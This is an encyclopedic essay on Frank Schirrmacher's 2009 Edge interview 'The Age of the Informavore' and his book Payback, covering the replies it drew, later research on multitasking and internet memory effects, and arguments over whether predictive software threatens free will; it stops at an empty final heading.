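# Frank Schirrmacher's "The Age of the Informavore" (2009)

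## What was the conversation, and how did it bring Payback to English readers?

*The Age of the Informavore* (2009) is an English-language interview with Frank Schirrmacher, a German newspaper publisher. An "informavore" is an organism that consumes information. John Brockman, a New York literary agent, spoke with Schirrmacher in Frankfurt in October 2009 and published the interview on his website, Edge, as a thirty-minute video with a transcript. Schirrmacher argued that the internet was changing how people think and remember, that software able to predict people's behavior would unsettle the idea of free will, and that Europe was unprepared for both. Sixteen people wrote replies, including the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

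The interview drew on Schirrmacher's book *Payback*, which came out in German in November 2009. In the subtitle, Schirrmacher promises to explain why people in the information age do what they do not want to do, and how they can regain control over their thinking. An English translation does not seem to have appeared, so readers without German had to rely on the interview.

### The publisher and the agent

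Schirrmacher had been one of the five publishers of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a leading national daily, since 1994. The German title, *Herausgeber*, covers more than "publisher" suggests. In Edge's memorial page, *Frank Schirrmacher 1959-2014* (2014), Brockman describes the job as a mix of section head, co-editor-in-chief and chief executive. Schirrmacher, who had started as a literary critic, ran the Feuilleton, the arts and ideas pages, and added a good deal of science to it. By 2009 he also had a very large readership outside the paper. *Das Methusalem-Komplott*, his book on Germany's ageing society, had sold more than a million copies in Germany. He died of a heart attack in June 2014, aged 54.

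Brockman uses Edge to publish essays by and interviews with scientists who write about basic human questions for the general public, a group he calls the "third culture". The site grew out of the Reality Club, a series of meetings in New York at which scientists and artists gave talks. It went online as Edge in 1996 and lost most of its artists because, according to Brockman in Edge's *How Is the Internet Changing the Way You Think?* (2010), the scientists all had email and the artists did not. The section where invited contributors reply to published pieces is still called the Reality Club. A reviewer in The Independent noted that many Edge participants are also clients of Brockman's agency. The replies to the Schirrmacher interview, including one from Brockman himself, come from a circle that he had picked as interviewer and publisher, though they were far from unanimous.

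The two men met through Hubert Burda, a German media owner, in early 2000. That May Schirrmacher published a manifesto calling on Europe to take up the third culture, and the FAZ began publishing its writers. Brockman had not heard from him for some time when Schirrmacher emailed from Vietnam in July 2009. He was working on the effect of information technology on human knowledge and wanted help with questions for the historian of science George Dyson, the computer scientist Danny Hillis, the economist Richard Thaler and Larry Page, a founder of Google. He was interested in Dyson's question of whether the price of machines that think might be people who don't, and in Hillis's forecast that ideas might one day evolve on the internet, outside human minds. Dozens of emails followed before Brockman visited Schirrmacher's Frankfurt office in October.

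Schirrmacher spoke English as a second language, and Brockman left the transcript almost as spoken because he thought correcting the grammar would take away the talk's spontaneity. As a result, the text jumps from Hegel and Schelling to Google, and from the protests in Iran to Paris Hilton, often without finishing the thought in between. In a friendly and fair reply, Kahneman called the interview an example of its own subject and recommended reading it very quickly, to get a vague sense of unease. Anyone who wants to know exactly what Schirrmacher claimed will often do better with the book.

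The date of *The Age of the Informavore* is slightly uncertain. One copy on Edge is dated 27 October 2009, while a second copy is dated 25 October, the date Brockman repeats in the memorial. It was certainly online by the 27th, because a blogger discussed it that day.

### The word

That blogger's post, *I am an Informavore* (2009), attributes the term to the American psychologist George Miller and names the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Pinker among those who popularized it. The attribution is second-hand. Schirrmacher credited "Daniel Dennett and others", and Pinker did not use the word in his reply.

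The usual definition of "informavore" appears on the 2009 page as an unsigned note beneath the title. In the memorial five years later, Brockman quoted the same sentences and attributed them to Schirrmacher. They are not in the transcript, where Schirrmacher speaks more loosely of "the human being as somebody eating information" and then moves on to calories and to healthy and unhealthy food.

*Payback* develops the idea further. Its chapter on "digital Darwinism" includes a subchapter called "Informavores rex", glossed as the king of the information-eaters, followed by headings about scent and the search for food, exploiters and explorers, and habitat and hunting ground. The model is information foraging, which treats a person searching online as an animal tracking prey. The searcher follows cues and moves on when a patch is exhausted. Brockman reports that Schirrmacher called this Darwinian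 side the most interesting part, because programmers build the foraging cues of prehistoric people into software.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog on academic publishing, welcomed the word "informavore" on the grounds that people have always been informavores. If so, Schirrmacher's title is wrong to assign the informavore to a particular age, since only the abundance of information is new. The media critic Douglas Rushkoff, replying on Edge, rejected the label and said that humans consume meaning, whereas a computer can digest more information than any person ever will. Schirrmacher's case survives the first point, since abundance can change people's habits even if their appetite for information is old. Rushkoff's objection is harder to answer because the food metaphor treats information as a quantity. Schirrmacher himself keeps returning to the question of how anyone still decides what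 is important, which is a worry about meaning.

### The book and the interview

*Payback* has two parts. The first, on why people do what they do not want to do, has twenty chapters and about 150 pages. It covers digital Taylorism (Schirrmacher's term for the pressure on the mind to keep pace with computers, as the body once had to keep pace with timed factory work), short-term memory, computers that get to know their users, and what he calls the transformation of human beings into mathematics. According to one chapter title, multitasking is bodily harm. The second part, on regaining control, has eight chapters and a little over sixty pages. Its subjects include exhaustion and burnout, people's failure to notice what they do not expect, fashions and bubbles, and the future of education.

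In the opening chapter, "Mein Kopf kommt nicht mehr mit" ("My head can't keep up"), Schirrmacher confesses that he can no longer meet the mental demands of the time. He directs his text messages, emails, feeds and phone calls like an air traffic controller, anxious to avoid a collision and worried that he has missed the one thing that mattered. He says he is no hermit, since he got a toy computer for his confirmation and happily joined the arms race for each new device. The weak point is his own brain, which he compares to a cheap phone trying to show a website full of technical tricks. Programmers use "graceful degradation" to let a site make do with less on such phones, but Schirrmacher says his brain is degrading without the grace.

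Schirrmacher then generalizes from his own mind to everyone's. Lawrence Lessig, a Stanford professor, declared "email bankruptcy" when eighty hours of work had not given him an overview of his inbox. A New York judge wanted to dismiss a juror for googling the case and found that eight more had done the same. The editor of an American literary magazine wrote to Schirrmacher that his doctoral students no longer seemed able to read Faulkner. Schirrmacher also cites a Berkeley estimate that people stored five exabytes of new information in 2003, and the writer Clay Shirky's estimate that Wikipedia represents 98 million hours of thought, as many hours as Americans spend watching television advertisements in one weekend. This evidence shows that there is a great deal of information and that some intelligent people find it hard to bear, but not that anyone's brain has changed. Yet in the same chapter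 Schirrmacher promises to demonstrate a physical change in the brain, comparable only to what the industrial revolution did to muscles and bodies.

Schirrmacher repeated much of this chapter nearly unchanged in the interview. In both, he quotes Dennett's remark that there is a population explosion of ideas and not enough brains for them, then turns to Darwin's reading of Thomas Malthus and concludes that ideas now fight for attention as animals fight for food. He also says in both that three nineteenth-century doctrines have returned as private habits: Taylorism as multitasking, Marxism ("communism" in the interview) as free content and unpaid work, and Darwinism as competition over information. The printer's file of *Payback* is dated 12 October 2009, so the text was all but fixed by the time the interview appeared, and Schirrmacher was summarising it for foreigners.

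Schirrmacher changed the starting point, however. The book begins with his own failing concentration, but he told Brockman that his question arose from work, from discussion and "especially watching other people". That is a weaker start, and it invited an easy retort. The computer scientist David Gelernter asked in his reply when people had ever not forgotten things. A man who says he has become forgetful himself is harder to dismiss, even if he proves no more. Schirrmacher also slightly changed how he presented the claim that thinking is leaving the body for digital platforms. In the book's first chapter he asserts it himself and says he means it literally, but in the interview he attributes it to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

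Schirrmacher left out something more important, the first chapter's prediction that if people let machines drive them, they will unlearn independent thought and submit, in almost every area of life, to the machines' "authoritarian rule". English readers got nothing so blunt. They were told instead that "we are not talking about cultural pessimism", which might have surprised German readers of that chapter.

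The book does give the disclaimer some support. Schirrmacher ends the chapter with what he calls an enormous opportunity. Perfect systems will help people, he writes, only if people allow themselves to be less perfect and build on what computers lack: creativity, tolerance and presence of mind. In its description of the book, his publisher likewise blames a habit of demanding from people only what is compatible with computers, rather than the technology itself. Almost none of this reached Edge. Schirrmacher and Brockman touch on what schools should teach and on Gigerenzer's work on heuristics, rules of thumb that give a good enough answer from little information, but Schirrmacher never says how anyone might win back control. The English version therefore lacked the harshest warning and most of the remedy, which made it both gentler and bleaker than the German one.

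Lanier's one plea in his reply was that Schirrmacher drop the tone of inevitability. A reader of *Payback* could answer that a whole part of the book is about resisting. But Schirrmacher also writes in the first chapter that no human being can escape the change, so Lanier was right about the tone.

The interview also covers three topical subjects that are missing from the book's opening chapter: the Pirate Party's two percent in the recent German election, the new government's plans and the shortage of German intellectuals who think in computational terms. Having an American interviewer and audience probably prompted Schirrmacher to discuss them.

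### Where it travelled

Blogs picked up the interview first. On 4 November, David Pescovitz's *Age of the Informavore* (2009) reproduced several of its opening paragraphs on Boing Boing, a popular blog on technology and culture. Free Government Information, a blog about public documents, shared the video in much the same words. On 10 November, The Scholarly Kitchen disputed Schirrmacher's statement that nobody had predicted the Web or Google, saying that people had essentially predicted both decades earlier. On 16 November, the Canadian legal blog Slaw published *The Impact of the Internet . . . Again* (2009), which misspelled Schirrmacher's name and counted him among the worriers who step back and see "an alarming big picture".

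Nicholas Carr gave the interview the most serious treatment. He had written the 2008 essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" and had already replied on Edge. In *The informavore in its cage*, on his blog Rough Type, he touched only briefly on forgetfulness and quoted Schirrmacher at length on prediction and free will, along with the psychologist John Bargh's reply. Carr worried that people would find it harder to tell whether their intentions were their own or had come from outside. A commenter whose twelfth-grade history class was reading Carr's book *The Big Switch* had gone on to the interview and was frightened by the thought of a Google chip in her head.

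Pescovitz and Carr do not mention *Payback*, and Free Government Information names it only because it copied Schirrmacher's biography from Edge. English readers got a set of themes and the catchy word "informavore", but few of them can have known about the book.

German critics, who could read the book itself, were less enthusiastic. Andrian Kreye, Feuilleton editor of the rival Süddeutsche Zeitung, reviewed it on 18 November under the title "Die Ich-Erschöpfung" ("The exhaustion of the self"). He thought *Payback* brought the digital debate up to date but did not advance it. He cited the conversations on Edge as proof that Schirrmacher could meet Dyson, Lanier and Gelernter as an equal. He was more troubled by the book's form, because the brackets, insertions and footnotes could barely hold the argument together. His colleague Johannes Boie was kinder in January. He wrote that German discussion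 of the internet had mostly been confined to media and copyright, and that *Payback* had given it the depth the subject deserved.

Boie also claimed that Schirrmacher was the source of Edge's annual question to its contributors for 2010, "How is the Internet changing the way you think?" According to Boie, whose German text is in Edge (2010), a collection of press coverage, Brockman took the question up after the interview. Brockman's introduction to the 2010 answers partly supports this. In it he names Schirrmacher and asks whether people are turning into a new species, informavores. But he lists Schirrmacher as one of seven people who had raised the matter, along with Carr, Shirky, Dyson and Hillis, and Carr's essay was more than a year older than the interview. Schirrmacher did not claim credit for the question. When the FAZ printed a selection of the answers on 8 January, he wrote that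 the heart of the debate was Dyson's question about machines that think. The interview was probably one of several prompts for the Edge question.

Edge's *Informavore* (2010) records a panel at the DLD conference in Munich on 24 January, where Schirrmacher spoke alongside two of his critics, Kreye and Gelernter. Gelernter's reply on Edge had been among the most dismissive. According to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's obituary, which Edge excerpted in its memorial, Schirrmacher barely left Gelernter's side for two days, and they formed a lasting friendship.

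*Payback* came out again in German, as an e-book in February 2010 and as a Pantheon paperback in August 2011. Brockman also printed the interview in English, as chapter 17 of his anthology *Culture*. In the contents list at Barnes & Noble, it comes directly after an exchange between Dyson and the playwright Richard Foreman on whether the internet is spreading people thin.

Edge republished the interview in June 2014, after Schirrmacher's death, and placed its opening lines at the top of its memorial. In 2009 Payback had been judged not to have taken the debate any further, but Kreye and two co-writers described it in their Süddeutsche obituary as one of the first great intellectual struggles with the dangers of digital technology to come from outside the digital world. They quoted Schirrmacher from the Edge interview to show that he had not been a cultural pessimist.

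## Does the internet change how people think?

Schirrmacher began with the observation that people around him were forgetting things and relying on gadgets to remember for them. He admitted that this was "just an experience", but he took it as a sign that something fundamental was happening. He argued that the internet is changing thought itself, partly through reasoning and partly by analogy with the nineteenth century. The sixteen people who replied attacked or defended different parts of his argument.

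### Ideas in competition

"The Age of the Informavore" argues that the internet multiplies information without increasing the attention people have, so ideas compete for attention in a Darwinian way, as animals compete for food. People then find it hard to say what is important, and they come to depend on software to select it for them.

The early steps of the argument are almost trivially sound, since an hour spent on one article is an hour not spent on any other. But this has been true for as long as there have been more books than anyone could read. Schirrmacher partly concedes this, since his own example of a contest between ideas is Hegel's victory over Schelling in nineteenth-century philosophy. He thinks the change is that the contest has moved into everyday thinking. Gelernter was unimpressed, writing that Gothic ribbed vaults drove out Norman barrel vaults around 1100, and that people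 have made an effort to remember certain things for as long as there have been things to remember. The journalist Annalena McAfee, a former editor of The Guardian's literary supplement, added that any good library has always held far more than one brain could handle.

The argument depends most on a later step, from competition between ideas to a lost sense of what matters. Here Schirrmacher mostly offers anecdotes about people who, when asked where the important information of their lives is, point to Facebook or their blog. His one real argument is that deciding what is important is "something very linear" and takes time, whereas in a real-time stream everything arrives at once and soon disappears. News of an uprising in Iran therefore competes on Twitter with news of Paris Hilton. Neither Gelernter nor McAfee answers this argument. A library may hold too many books, but new ones don't keep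 interrupting a reader who has just started one. Schirrmacher should have spent more of the interview on this problem of pace and less on quantity.

Nick Bilton, then a design editor at The New York Times, thought the question of what is important was easy to answer, because everyone can now decide for themselves. He wrote that people who grew up online feel no need to consume everything, but take what they want and rely on their community, "their swarm", to filter the rest. Carr replied that perhaps people will choose freely, or perhaps they will "school like fish in the Web's algorithmic currents", each convinced of going its own way. He also expected competition among ideas to favour short and simple ones over long or ambiguous ones. Bilton's wording supports Carr's doubt about free choice, because someone who lets a swarm do the filtering has given up a good part of the choice. The writer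 Evgeny Morozov, who like Bilton and Carr had no data, gave a reason to expect the swarm to narrow people's tastes. When teenagers can see which songs and films their friends have picked, and know that their friends can see theirs, they have a strong incentive to conform, however much is on offer.

John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, had "fiercely mixed feelings." He wrote that people can explore human knowledge more deeply, while their grasp of the whole gets shallower. Rushkoff, who had objected that humans consume meaning rather than information, was more pessimistic. He thought that handing arithmetic to machines should have freed people for contemplation and invention, but that computers discourage both.

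Pinker wrote that critics of new technology treat whatever they grew up with as the standard. He proposed imagining the reverse change, in which people who already had Wikipedia were offered the Encyclopaedia Britannica as a new invention to replace it. It would cost several thousand dollars, cover only academic topics, give each article to a single author and never change until the owner threw out the whole set. He asked whether anyone would think this made people smarter. He added that diners who check facts on their phones soon find out how often they are wrong.

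The thought experiment works well against nostalgia, but it compares reference works, and Schirrmacher's complaint was about readers. Wikipedia can be a better encyclopaedia than Britannica even if a person reading it with eleven other windows open takes in less. To test Schirrmacher's claim, Pinker would have to reverse reading habits too, and imagine a world of constant interruption in which people are then given uninterrupted afternoons.

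Schirrmacher also claimed that every system connected with thinking or knowledge was in crisis, and listed publishers, newspapers, television, universities and schools. Gelernter disagreed, and named cable television, film and architecture as healthy. Only television is on both lists. Gelernter's examples show that Schirrmacher exaggerated, but they don't cover newspapers or universities. Schirrmacher never separates the possible causes of these crises. A newspaper may be in crisis because its advertisers moved to the web, even if its readers think as well as they ever did.

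### The motor in the head

In the late nineteenth century, Schirrmacher says, scientists in Germany and Austria debated the "human motor" and how to adapt workers' muscles to the new machines. Now, he says, the brain, "the human muscle in the head", similarly has to adapt to computers, and multitasking is the exercise. The name "digital Taylorism" comes from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers' movements to speed them up.

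As evidence of the earlier episode, Schirrmacher says the term "calories" was invented in the late nineteenth century to get the most out of the workforce. That date is about sixty years too late. The French chemist Nicolas Clément was already using the calorie as a unit of heat in the 1820s, in lectures on heat engines. Late in the century, physiologists made it a common measure of food and of the working body. The error does the analogy little harm and may even help it, since a unit first used in the study of engines was later applied to workers' food.

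A more serious objection comes from Gigerenzer, the German psychologist whom Schirrmacher cites as an ally. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous mathematical tables like a factory. A handful of leading mathematicians devised the formulas, seven or eight trained people worked in the middle, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage later reasoned that if people who understood so little of the whole could do the work, a machine could do it too. On this account, managers had divided up mental labour a century before the debate about the human motor, and the computer grew out of that division, so Schirrmacher's sequence of muscles first and brains now is too neat.

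Bargh objected to the idea that multitasking is foreign to the brain. He wrote that the brain constantly does many things at once, most of them outside awareness. People are bad at *conscious* multitasking, such as talking on the phone while driving, because conscious attention is limited. A skill needs less of it with practice, so a basketball star can plan his route through the defence without thinking about his dribbling. This leaves Schirrmacher a narrower but still serious claim, because reading and writing emails, unlike dribbling, require conscious attention however often one does them.

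Schirrmacher's claims that communism and Darwinism are also returning in private life add little to his case. He uses "communism" to describe unpaid work, but when a company profits from that work, the arrangement is closer to what Marx criticized than to what he wanted. Schirrmacher mostly uses "Darwinism" to mean that some websites get more traffic than others.

Schirrmacher's most original point in this part of the interview is about blame, though he supports it only with people he has met. A worker worn out by the assembly line could say that the system was inhuman. The person worn out by multitasking says "it's my problem" and apologises for being forgetful and overloaded, treating a political grievance as a personal failing. Two of the replies make related points. The New York Times columnist Virginia Heffernan observed that internet users feel anxiety and "even some self-loathing",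 perhaps because they consume information while it consumes them. Morozov thought social networks would make failure harder to bear, because people would be reminded constantly that their old friends had better jobs, instead of learning it at an occasional class reunion. He was one of the few contributors to put a date on a forecast, expecting the damage to character to show within five to ten years, once the students of 2009 had become parents and professionals.

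### Thinking outside the body

Schirrmacher credits Gigerenzer with the idea that thinking "somehow leaves the brain" for the internet. This worries him because, he says, his own brain decided for centuries what was important to him, and soon something else will.

Gelernter rejected this on principle, arguing that complex processes outside the body are not thinking unless they are conscious. A thunderstorm is highly organised, but nobody concludes that the atmosphere has thoughts. If we stretch the word to cover natural selection, he argued, we have "defined thinking out of existence". That is a fair point about the word, but Schirrmacher's worry doesn't depend on what we call thinking. If a search engine ranks ten pages and a person reads the first, the software has done some of the selecting.

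Gigerenzer's own reply is calmer than Schirrmacher's account of his views. He describes minds and tools as one system in which each adapts to the other. Writing made long-term memory less important, and schools gave up most of their memory training to teach reading and writing. In exchange, people could compare texts and do higher arithmetic, which quickly becomes too hard without written notation. Gigerenzer concludes that "it's neither loss nor gain, but both." This also answers Gelernter's remark that Schirrmacher had merely described the invention of writing. Even if he had, writing did change how people think, so the comparison supports Schirrmacher's main point, though it makes his claim less novel and somewhat less alarming.

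Schirrmacher and Gigerenzer agree that people can lose particular skills. Schirrmacher describes an "amputation of heuristics" that starts when people stop calculating because they own a calculator, and he predicts it will spread to many other rules of thumb. Gigerenzer offers only a single anecdote, about a bank accountant who could not work out 20 percent of 500 euros without a machine.

McAfee wanted better evidence before deciding whether digital technology was changing human behaviour: studies linking attention disorders to computer use, figures on memory loss among the young, and brain scans comparing people who multitask with people who do not. Lacking these, she offered her own impression that young people had become nicer, but did not claim it was strong evidence.

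### The evidence on multitasking

Some of what McAfee wanted had appeared two months earlier. Schirrmacher says "very recent studies" show how hard multitasking is for the brain, but doesn't name them. The most likely candidate is a Stanford University experiment by Ophir, Nass and Wagner (2009), in *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, which was published that August and immediately made the news. Schmid (2009), in *Folks who multitask the most aren't so good at it, study says*, reported for the Associated Press that the researchers had studied 262 undergraduates and were "totally shocked" by the result.

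The students filled in a questionnaire on how often they used one medium while using another. The researchers then compared the heaviest and lightest multitaskers on laboratory tasks. In one, students had to remember two target objects shown among up to six distractors. The 19 heavy multitaskers did worse as the number of distractors rose, but the 22 light ones did not. In other tasks, with fifteen students in each group, heavy multitaskers made more false alarms when they had to hold a series of items in memory, and they were slower to switch between sorting numbers and sorting letters. The slower switching was surprising, because multitaskers practise switching all day. The differences were large, between about 0.7 and 1.2 standard deviations.

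The differences the Stanford study found between heavy and light media multitaskers shrank when other researchers looked for them. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017), in *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, reran the tasks with the original computer programs, first with 23 students in Indonesia and then with 30 in the Netherlands. Only five of their fourteen tests gave a significant result in the expected direction, and only two of those were convincing on a stricter analysis. They then pooled 39 results from their own and earlier work. The average difference was 0.17 standard deviations, and it fell to between zero and 0.07 once they corrected for small, probably unpublished studies with disappointing results. A researcher would need 428 people in each group to detect even the uncorrected difference reliably, while the Stanford groups had fifteen to twenty-two.

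They also found that the questionnaire measures the share of media time that people spend multitasking, so someone who watches television with a laptop for one hour a day can get the same score as someone who does it for sixteen. This makes it a poor test of whether the internet wears down attention with use.

A larger analysis by Parry and le Roux (2021), *“Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers” Ten Years On*, covers 118 results and separates self-ratings from laboratory tests. Heavier multitaskers reported more problems with attention and self-control, with a correlation of about 0.20. On the laboratory tests the correlation was only 0.09, and after correction for missing studies it was 0.03 and no longer significant. In the biggest sample in the analysis, 261 people, the correlation on the original task with distractors was 0.02.

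This gap matters for Schirrmacher because he also relied on what people said about themselves. Those people may still have been right. Someone who can concentrate during a fifteen-minute test in a quiet room may still choose to look up at every message at home. Parry and le Roux discuss an explanation of this kind, in which heavy multitaskers can focus normally but habitually don't. That would be a real change in behaviour, but Schirrmacher made the stronger claim that the tool is "powerful enough to change the human being".

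Researchers did later carry out brain scans, the other item on McAfee's list. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein cite a study in which heavy multitaskers had less dense grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps to control attention. But a single scan cannot show whether the multitasking or the difference in grey matter came first. People who are easily distracted may multitask more, and the same doubt applies to almost all of the questionnaire studies.

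Recent studies have not confirmed the Stanford result. Colvett, Bales and Jennings (2025), in *High and Low Media Multitaskers Differ on Cued But Not Voluntary Task*, found that heavy multitaskers lost less time than light ones when cued to switch tasks, the reverse of the 2009 result. Caprì (2026), in *Media Multitasking and Cognitive Abilities*, tested 214 Italian students on attention, memory, reasoning and word association and found no overall link with multitasking, though heavier multitaskers did slightly worse at finding a word that connects three others. Abrahamse, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *Media-Multitasking and Attentional Control*, conclude that after nearly two decades of research, researchers broadly agree that multitasking harms performance on whatever a person is doing at the time, but have no robust answer on whether it does lasting harm. The evidence therefore supports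 Schirrmacher's claim that multitasking is a real problem for the brain, but gives little support to his claim that the tool reshapes its user.

### The evidence on memory

The best-known research on forgetting came two years after the interview, in 2011, when the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published four experiments in *Science* on what people soon called the "Google effect". Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, describes two findings from this research. People who expected to have later access to information remembered less of the information itself and more about where to find it. People who had just faced hard trivia questions also seemed to be thinking about the internet.

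The second finding rests on a single experiment with 46 undergraduates. They answered easy or hard questions, then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue, while remembering a six-digit number. After hard questions they responded more slowly to words such as "Google" than to ordinary words, presumably because the meaning distracted them from the colour. In 2018 another team repeated the experiment with 234 people and found no effect. Sparrow objected that they had repeated words, changed how the six-digit number was used and included computer terms that had become outdated since the original experiment in 2006. Hesselmann met these objections by using new German words and giving a number before every trial. He tested 117 people and analysed data from 89. Internet words slowed them by about 70 milliseconds after easy questions and not at all after hard ones, the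 opposite of the original pattern. The data favoured no effect by about five to one.

Neither replication repeated the recall experiments, which are much closer to what Schirrmacher described. Later research on cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to do part of one's remembering or thinking, is consistent with their results. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* describes work in which the psychologists Kelly and Risko found that people relied on an external store when they knew they could consult it later, and put effort into studying when they knew they could not. This sensible behaviour shows people deciding where to direct their effort, but it doesn't show whether their memories have got any worse.

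Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate effect. It was stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already knew a lot. The average is somewhat suspect. Individual results range from 0.85 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 4.38 in the expected one, which is large enough to raise questions about the method. The analysis also combines recall tests with brain measurements and questionnaires on how clever people feel, and it leaves out unpublished work, which tends to include more experiments that found no effect. The analysis makes some kind of Google effect likely, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

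The habit of offloading may matter more than any loss of memory. According to the research that *Get the unbalance right* reviews, reminders and similar aids usually improve performance on the task at hand, but people use them more than they need to, and use them more if they have been free to do so before. People with little confidence in their own performance rely on them most. If so, the overloaded people Schirrmacher met, who were sure the fault was theirs, were especially likely to become dependent on their gadgets.

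## Do machines that predict people threaten free will?

Schirrmacher expected that software that remembers things for people would start predicting the people themselves. He thought this would turn free will, "always a kind of theoretical question", into a practical one. His starting point was an interview that Edge had published almost twelve years earlier.

### From the milk monitor to the concert

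Pattie Maes (1998), in *Intelligence Augmentation*, described the "software agents" she was building at the MIT Media Lab. The simplest would monitor the fridge and remind her to buy milk as she drove past the supermarket. Others would track what a person read, detect that he never missed an article about Apple, and offer to highlight such articles for him. Her company, Firefly, sold software that found people with similar tastes and passed on their recommendations, without using any information about the books or restaurants themselves. Maes, for example, wanted to hear from other people who liked eating brains and kidneys.

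Maes was frank about the drawbacks. Adapting a line of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, she said that "every extension of ourselves is an amputation", and gave the example of people losing their tricks for mental arithmetic because of the pocket calculator. Schirrmacher's "amputation of heuristics", which also begins with the calculator, very probably comes from these remarks. Maes also warned that an agent that chose someone's news would give that person tunnel vision, and she preferred one that left the newspaper whole and highlighted parts of it. Brockman objected that companies with something to sell would control the agents. Maes answered that the data would belong to the user alone. Brockman asked if that was naive. It was, but Maes said no and pointed to a proposed technical standard that would let people decide what each website learned about them.

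Schirrmacher remembered Brockman and Lanier asking Maes about free will. In the published interview nobody mentions it, and Lanier comes up only as someone Maes had already debated elsewhere. Either way, the 2009 argument about free will is Schirrmacher's own. He thought the issue had become serious because prediction was improving and would soon work in real time. Children were growing up with iTunes Genius, an Apple feature that recommended music based on what a listener already owned. Soon, he said, Google would know in advance whether tonight's concert was good or bad, "because they know how people talk about it". He asked what this would mean for free will, but said little more in answer than that algorithms "calculate certain predictabilities" and that psychologists such as Bargh deny free will exists.

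The concert is an odd example. A forecast based on what people are saying is about the concert or audiences in general, and a critic who saw the previous night's show could make it too. In his reply, the film-maker Jesse Dylan changed the example so that Google knows whether you are enjoying a Neil Young concert before you know it yourself. That is much more unsettling and closer to what Schirrmacher needed, but neither of them explains how Google would do it.

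### Selection, suspicion and bots

Schirrmacher's argument about selection is better. Phones and webcams record more and more, and somewhere there may be a student who is "much better than any of the thinkers we know". Nobody can look through all of it, so "we will be dependent on systems that calculate". This argument doesn't require a theory of the mind, because even someone who chooses freely among ten articles depends on whoever picked those ten out of ten million.

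Newspaper readers have always depended on others to choose what they see, and Schirrmacher made those choices every day. But his readers knew who he was and could write in to complain, whereas Google, he pointed out, does not show anyone its code. Rushkoff compared every search to a "Hail Mary pass" (a desperate long throw in American football) into an "opaque black box". Dyson was more hopeful. He thought Google and Facebook were getting steadily better at vague questions, such as what is important, because they worked like analog computers, which tolerate ambiguity.

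Turning to politics, Schirrmacher said that the new German government was discussing how to predict terrorist acts from blogs, and that this "can go farther and farther". He did not consider how badly such a system might work. Suppose that a million people write blogs, that a hundred of them are planning an attack, and that a program judges each person correctly nine times out of ten. It will flag 90 of the plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of its suspects will be guilty. An error rate that hardly matters for selling music is disastrous for policing. The innocent suspects' wills are as free as before, but they may lose their liberty because the program predicts badly.

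He also said that politicians were interested in Google's PageRank, which ranks pages by the links between them, and in starting "information cascades". Economists use that term for cases where people copy earlier choices and disregard what they know themselves, so that a few early movers can decide the outcome. Schirrmacher meant something more like a flood, "a kind of artificial information overload", and said that blogs and bots had already produced such floods in recent elections, though he named no case. Bots can pose as the early movers whom others copy, or bury a story under rubbish, without needing to predict what any particular voter will do.

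The idea of governing by prediction dates back to at least 1948, when a Dominican friar imagined a governing machine in *Le Monde*. He doubted that it could work because people's reactions keep changing the rules of the game. Carr quoted the friar in a note under his post on Rough Type.

### Predictable, steerable, unfree

Schirrmacher conflates three claims: that software can predict people, that its owners can steer them, and that people have no free will. Any of these could be true without the others.

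If a man always orders fish, his friends can predict what he will order tonight, but his choice is no less free. They predict correctly because he likes fish. To conclude that prediction rules out free will, Schirrmacher would have to add that nobody can foresee a free choice. Some philosophers hold a similar view, that a person chooses freely only if he could have chosen differently given exactly the same past. Even on their view, a recommendation program is little evidence against free will, because it estimates probabilities, and a good guess about someone's next purchase does not show that he could not have bought something else.

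Prediction does not bring control either. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. A shop may know that people who buy one band's records tend to buy another's, but not know how to make anyone dislike either band. To steer people, someone must know what causes their choices and be able to change one of those causes. Steering can also work without much prediction. An advertiser can raise sales by five percent without ever learning which customers the advertisement persuaded.

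Steering a person also doesn't always make him less free. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking has steered him, but most people would still call the decision his own. It would be different if the doctor had bypassed the patient's judgement. And if people have no free will, it doesn't follow that anyone can control or predict them, since a roulette ball has no will and casinos still can't predict where it will land. It also becomes hard to say what Google is taking away, since people would have had no free will before the internet either.

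In his reply, Pinker defines free will as a "goal-directed, intermittently unified, knowledge-sensitive decision-making system", which natural selection built into the prefrontal cortex, rather than as an immaterial soul. Anyone who knows what such a system wants and believes can often predict what it will do, and it would be a worse system if they couldn't. So prediction does not threaten free will in Pinker's sense. Although he did not pursue the point, control over information might, because a system that responds to knowledge depends on whoever supplies it.

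He did praise Schirrmacher for avoiding fatalism. Lanier, however, read the same interview and begged Schirrmacher to "shed the tone of inevitability". Lanier took the ideas Schirrmacher reported to mean that people lack free will but the internet has it. He thought this was absurd, because people built the internet and put in all the information it contains. He also thought it was politically dangerous, because if the message of modern life is that computers exist and people don't, most people will reject modern life and religious fanatics will benefit.

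Lanier was right that a ranking formula is not inevitable, since the people who wrote it can rewrite it, though they may not. Carr agreed that individuals can resist but was less sure that society as a whole can. He suspected that if people were turning into informavores, it was "probably because we want to".

McAfee wanted the recommendations and was willing to trade her free will for them. She reckoned that the programs got her taste right 90 percent of the time, more often than her best friend or the manager of the record shop. She also thought her birthplace, her parents' religion and her genes had surely compromised her free will already. But she may not have to trade anything. A program that correctly guesses she will love the new Alice Munro leaves her as free as before. She would become less free only if it stopped showing her anything else, which is the tunnel vision that worried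 Maes.

Bilton said that free will lies in people's ability to share their stories with anyone who wants them, not in an algorithm at Google or Amazon. Brockman called the presence or absence of free will "a trivial concern" compared with understanding how radical the changes were.

### The emails to Dyson

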